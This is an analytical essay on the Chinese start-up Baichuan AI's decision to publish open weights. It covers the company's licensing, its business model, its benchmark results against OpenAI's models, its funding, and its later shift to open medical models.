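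Companies across the industry also used the term "open source" loosely. Meta applied it to Llama 2, although that model's license fails the same definition, and it would be unreasonable to expect a Chinese start-up to be stricter than Meta. DeepLearning.AI's article described the new Chinese models as "open source for some users", which is a fair compromise.

The name "open source" was only slightly misleading for researchers, but it was wrong about what mattered most to businesses. A company that adopts open-source software expects that nobody can refuse or revoke its permission to use it, and Baichuan could do both. The term "open weights" describes what Baichuan published without implying that permission was guaranteed.

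## Why Baichuan gave some models away, and whether it helped to catch up with OpenAI

Baichuan paid to train models that anyone could download, and it charged no license fees for them. Wang explained why mainly in interviews on August 8, 2023, when he announced the closed Baichuan-53B, and around the launch of Baichuan 2 on September 6.

### Reasons for publishing weights

Baichuan needed a reputation, and according to Pandaily, Wang said in August that open release let a company that had started later than Zhipu AI and MiniMax show its technical strength. This was sensible, because outsiders can test a downloaded model as harshly as they like. Wang did not seem worried about the lack of income, saying that if the technology kept improving, it would "generate its own business model".

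He also predicted that 80 percent of companies would use open models. Pandaily's English is garbled here, but he seems to have reasoned that open models are compact and that closed ones cannot be adapted well enough to many uses. In September, TMTPost reported the forecast as 80 percent of "scenarios", which is a different claim, since a company might use an open model for one small task and pay for a closed one for everything else. Neither report explains where the number came from, so he probably meant little more than "most".

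Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024) describes the kind of user Wang had in mind. In mid-2023, Xue Dong of East China University of Science and Technology was planning MindChat, a chatbot for psychological support. After weighing the cost of closed models and the risk to users' privacy, Xue's team chose open ones and released three versions of MindChat that July. The team used models from Baichuan, Alibaba and a group that included the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Open weights made Baichuan's model easy to adopt, but the team could have dropped it just as easily.

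Wang thought Baichuan could offer both open and closed models. He said in August that business customers need both kinds, whereas a phone runs either Android or iOS. An insurer, for example, could sort private claims with a small model on its own computers and pay for a larger one to draft its brochures.

Wang and the company also appealed to the national interest. In July, Baichuan said in a news release sent to TechNode that China urgently needed its own open-source model ecosystem. At the September launch of Baichuan 2, Wang said that the era of relying on Llama 2 was over. Baichuan 2 gave Chinese developers a domestic model that was better than Llama 2 in Chinese, though its license was stricter.

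The Baichuan 2 technical report also gives a scientific reason for releasing the models. Yang and colleagues argue that researchers need a model's parameters to study it deeply or train it further, and that LLaMA's release had sped up research by others. They hoped outsiders would make the models safer and use the checkpoints to study training.

Wang did not claim in any of this that publishing weights would help Baichuan catch up with OpenAI. He came closest in August, when Pandaily paraphrased him as crediting Baichuan-13B's lead in Chinese to repeated improvement made possible by open source. But Baichuan had released the 13B model only 26 days after its first model, and training alone would have taken about a week, so outside developers had little time to influence it. Baichuan 2 came out eight weeks after the 13B model, and Yang and colleagues attribute its gains to the much larger amount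 of training text. Baichuan certainly benefited from another company's openness, because it copied the design of Meta's LLaMA.

Reporters sometimes made the connection between open models and competing with OpenAI themselves. The headline of BTW Media's *China’s Baichuan Intelligence Unveils Open Source Language Model to Compete with OpenAI* makes it, but the article mentions only Wang's aim of building China's OpenAI. TMTPost wrote in September that Baichuan now had both open and closed models and hoped to build the best Chinese rival to GPT, so its claim was about the two kinds of model together.

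Translation adds to the confusion. In Li's short account of the August interviews, Wang said that the United States had clearly embraced open-source models. Pandaily's longer version quotes him as saying there was "no suspense" in the United States about open-source or general models, while in China anyone might still build the best one. That sounds like a remark about how open the Chinese market was to newcomers.

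### How the closed models were supposed to earn money

Baichuan-53B, the company's first closed model, focused on writing text, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI startup Baichuan rolls out third LLM in four months* (2023). On September 25, Baichuan replaced it with Baichuan2-53B and opened an API, which lets customers' software send text to the model on Baichuan's servers and receive its answers. Pandaily's *Baichuan AI Releases Baichuan2-53B, Expands into To B Field with OpenAPI* described this as the start of the company's commercial business.

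At two bytes per parameter, a 53B model needs about 106 gigabytes of memory, more than four times what an Nvidia 3090 has. Even if Baichuan had published such a model, many customers would have found it easier to pay for access than to run it themselves.

Wang described the business as having three tiers. Customers have real problems and their own data, service firms connect a model to the customers' systems, and companies like Baichuan supply the model. A bank might hire a software firm to build an assistant for its staff, and the firm would pay Baichuan each time the assistant used the model. Wang thought sales to businesses might have limited room to grow but were more certain than sales to consumers. Baichuan would turn to consumers later, and he told TMTPost to expect a "super application" around the first quarter of 2024.

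The free models could also have served as samples, since a service firm that had learned to use Baichuan-13B was a likely customer for the larger model. Wang did not make this argument in the August interviews, but it fits his three tiers.

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, rejected the approach. He argued that closed models would pull further ahead and that open ones would struggle to earn back their cost, Caixin reported in 2024. Alibaba can still earn money from its free models, because it runs a large cloud business and can rent customers the computers to run them. Baichuan had no such business, so it had to sell access to its own closed models, which had to be clearly better than anything its customers could download from Alibaba or anyone else.

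### What Wang predicted

On April 10, 2023, the day he announced the company, Wang told TMTPost that Baichuan could catch up with ChatGPT "within this year", but that catching up with "ChatGPT4 and ChatGPT5" would take "probably 3 years, or at least 2 years". OpenAI had released GPT-4 four weeks earlier, and GPT-5 did not yet exist. Wang also expected to launch a model in June that was comparable to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Baichuan released its 7B model that month and did not announce the 53B model until August.

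In June, Wang made a broader forecast to Bloomberg, in the article that IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog reposted. He said China was three years behind the United States but might catch up in less time than that. The forecast was about the whole country, so it could come true even if Baichuan failed.

Wang did not expect to lead in research. One of his early slogans was to be one step slower than OpenAI in ideals and three steps faster in putting them to use, according to Damo Caijing (2026) in *百川智能联创全员出走，王小川孤军奋战* ("All of Baichuan's co-founders leave, and Wang Xiaochuan fights on alone").

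### Baichuan 2 against OpenAI's models

Yang and colleagues compare Baichuan 2 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI sold to developers, and with GPT-4. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Baichuan2-13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (Chinese) | 58.1 | 51.1 | 68.4 |
| CMMLU (Chinese) | 62.0 | 54.1 | 70.3 |
| Gaokao (Chinese) | 54.3 | 47.1 | 66.2 |
| AGIEval (both languages) | 48.2 | 46.1 | 63.3 |
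| MMLU (English) | 59.2 | 68.5 | 83.9 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 48.8 | 61.6 | 75.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 52.8 | 57.8 | 90.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 17.1 | 52.4 | 69.5 |

Baichuan2-13B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on four of the eight tests, all of them wholly or partly in Chinese. This was impressive for a five-month-old company, and it supports Wang's September claim that Baichuan had surpassed GPT models in some applications. But the model did worse on the other four, including a mathematics test, even though Baichuan had almost certainly trained it on that test's training questions. In programming, it solved only about 28 of the 164 problems, while GPT-3.5 Turbo solved about 86.

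In September 2023, Baichuan 2 might have been as useful as ChatGPT to a student revising Chinese history, but a programmer would soon have noticed that it was worse at writing code. Multiple-choice exams test knowledge, and Baichuan had collected a great deal of Chinese text. Writing a working program requires getting a longer series of steps right.

GPT-4 led on every test, by 8 points on CMMLU and 52 on HumanEval. Its lead was smallest on the tests in Chinese.

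The table is not enough to judge Wang's forecast for 2023, because Baichuan's strongest model was the closed one. Pandaily's report on the launch of Baichuan-53B includes praise for the model's reasoning and Wang's opinion that it was "at the forefront in the field of humanities", but no exam scores. Baijing Lab (2026), in *百川最后一位联创离职，王小川是如何掉队的* ("Baichuan's last co-founder leaves: how Wang Xiaochuan fell behind"), quotes an unnamed model developer at a large Chinese company as saying that the Chinese firms had all more or less caught up with GPT-3.5, but that GPT-4 required breakthroughs in reasoning. Wang's forecast was therefore probably about right for ChatGPT, at least in Chinese.

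### Downloads and investors

By early September 2023, people had downloaded Baichuan's open models more than 5 million times, according to TMTPost, including 3.37 million times from Hugging Face in the previous month. The models had clearly attracted attention, but the count may exceed the number of users, since one developer may download the same model many times and automated systems may fetch it again whenever they restart. The count also cannot show whether anyone built a useful product, paid for the closed model or sent back an improvement.

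On October 17, Baichuan announced that it had raised $300 million from investors including Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. Li reported in *New unicorn is born* that the company was now worth more than $1 billion and had reached that value faster than any other Chinese large-model start-up. The open models may have helped, since they had given investors something to test.

But investors had many other reasons. Wang had already taken one company public, and much of his old team had rejoined him. Lei Jun, the founder of Xiaomi, reportedly played a pivotal role in the round, and other language-model companies with links to Tsinghua also had high valuations. ijiwei's *Chinese AI startup Baichuan AI secures $300 million investment* noted that Baichuan by then had two closed models as well as four open ones.

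The timing also weakens the case. Wang said in August that the first round had valued Baichuan at more than $500 million. If he meant the $50 million raised by April, investors had valued the company that highly before it released any model. He also predicted in August, before Baichuan 2 came out, that the next round would value it at more than $1 billion. Open release may well have helped, but the record gives no way to separate its effect from the effects of Wang's reputation and the enthusiasm for AI in 2023.

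### The retreat from general models

Baichuan kept its later general models closed. DoNews, a Chinese technology site, lists a model for very long texts in October 2023, a new series of APIs in December, and Baichuan 4 in May 2024, along with the company's first AI assistant for consumers. The assistant came a little later than Wang had promised. He had also told TMTPost to expect a trillion-parameter model by the end of 2023, but DoNews lists no such launch.

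For a while, the business seemed to work. Baichuan raised another 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) in July 2024, at a valuation of 20 billion yuan. A former employee told Baijing Lab that API revenue passed 100 million yuan (about $14 million) that year, helped by customers in finance, though this fell far short of the cost of training. Baijing Lab cites an estimate that matching GPT-4 would cost a Chinese developer at least $40 million to $50 million. In *China's AI Model Race Enters 2.0 Era*, from January 2025, Liu still counted Baichuan among the country's six leading start-ups.

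On March 8, 2025, DoNews relayed a report that Baichuan had abandoned its general business with companies, stopped training new general models and committed to medicine. In his first forecast, 23 months earlier, Wang had said that matching GPT-4 would take at least two years. In April, he told staff that the company had spread itself too thin.

Baijing Lab reported that almost all the co-founders opposed the decision and that Wang overruled them. Hong Tao had left in December 2024, and Chen Weipeng left in March 2025. Ru Liyun, the last to go, had wanted Baichuan to concentrate on programming. Programming became the first big commercial market for AI, and the models used for it came from companies that had kept improving their general models.

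Competitors' open releases probably made the decision easier. The model developer who spoke to Baijing Lab said start-ups feared spending a fortune to match GPT-4, only for OpenAI or a large Chinese company to give away an equally good model. In 2023, Wang had counted on open models to win Baichuan attention while closed ones earned the money. But once richer companies were giving away strong models too, a closed model that was no better than theirs was hard to sell.

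Wang told reporters in May 2026 that his biggest mistake was pursuing too many lines of work at once, including general models and medicine. He did not regret leaving the race to build general models, and said that a stock market listing would not have made him less anxious. Zhipu and MiniMax, the rivals he had worried about in 2023, have both gone public.

### Who leads in open weights now

Baichuan is no longer a leader in the field it helped to open up. In July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering developers hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and all open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, the name Zhipu now uses abroad. Baidu, which was once reluctant to publish weights, now does so too.

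This partly supports Wang's 80 percent forecast, but OpenRouter's figures measure the amount of text its own customers process, not the share of companies using open models. Wang expected businesses to choose open models because they were small and adaptable. Developers now choose many of them because they are capable and cheap, and often pay someone else to run them.

Publishing weights can also help a model reach users when its developer lacks the computing capacity to serve them, an advantage that Wang did not mention in 2023. Moonshot AI, another Chinese start-up, ran out of capacity and had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled its enormous Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that if a company opens such a model to outsiders, other companies can run it on their own machines.

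Wang's forecast for China has held up much better than his forecast for Baichuan. In their August opinion article *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, Shao and Graylin (2026) estimate that the best open models may be only a few months behind the closed ones. They note that a small DeepSeek model scored within one point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on an independent index. China has not fully caught up, but in three years it has narrowed a gap that Wang put at three years to a few months. Shao and Graylin partly credit open release, which let Chinese companies draw on researchers around the world. They also credit American limits on chip exports, which forced those companies to make their models more efficient.

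### Open models for medicine

Baichuan did return to open weights, but for medical models. It trained the 14.5-billion-parameter Baichuan-M1 from scratch on 20 trillion tokens, according to LabIndex's *Baichuan-M1*. It built Baichuan-M2, released in 2025, by training Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B further on medical questions. A compressed version runs on a single graphics card, so a hospital can keep patients' records in the building. TMTPost put the cost of the hardware at about $1,400. Wang had argued for small, adaptable models in 2023, and Baichuan was now applying that argument to medicine.

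Baichuan built M2's successor, Baichuan-M3, on Alibaba's Qwen3 and released it in January 2026. Both M2 and M3 carry the Apache 2.0 license, so businesses no longer have to apply to Baichuan for permission. China now has the domestic open models that Wang had called for, but Baichuan depends on a competitor for them. In a November 2025 interview carried by Tencent News, Kai-Fu Lee, who had also set out to build China's OpenAI, advised other start-ups to build on the large companies' open models and concentrate on applications.

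In medicine, Baichuan has passed OpenAI on some tests. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the company's paper on its M3 model, reports that M3 scored 44.4 on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations that OpenAI designed, and beat GPT-5.2. M3 also led on questioning patients, ordering tests and making diagnoses, though on a benchmark that Baichuan had created. M3 came out two years and nine months after Wang said that matching GPT-5 would probably take three years. But he was talking about general models, and M3 was built on a general model that Alibaba had trained.

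Baichuan may be closing its models again. The abstract of *Baichuan-M3* links to the model's weights, but the abstract of *Baichuan-M4* (Yang, Piao and colleagues, 2026), which describes the next model, does not. Yicai reported in July that two Beijing hospitals, one for cancer and one for children, are testing systems built with M4 (*百川智能WAIC首次展现M4专科能力*, 2026). Wang now hopes to earn money from patients, drug companies and hospitals, according to Damo Caijing, which doubts that enough of them will pay.
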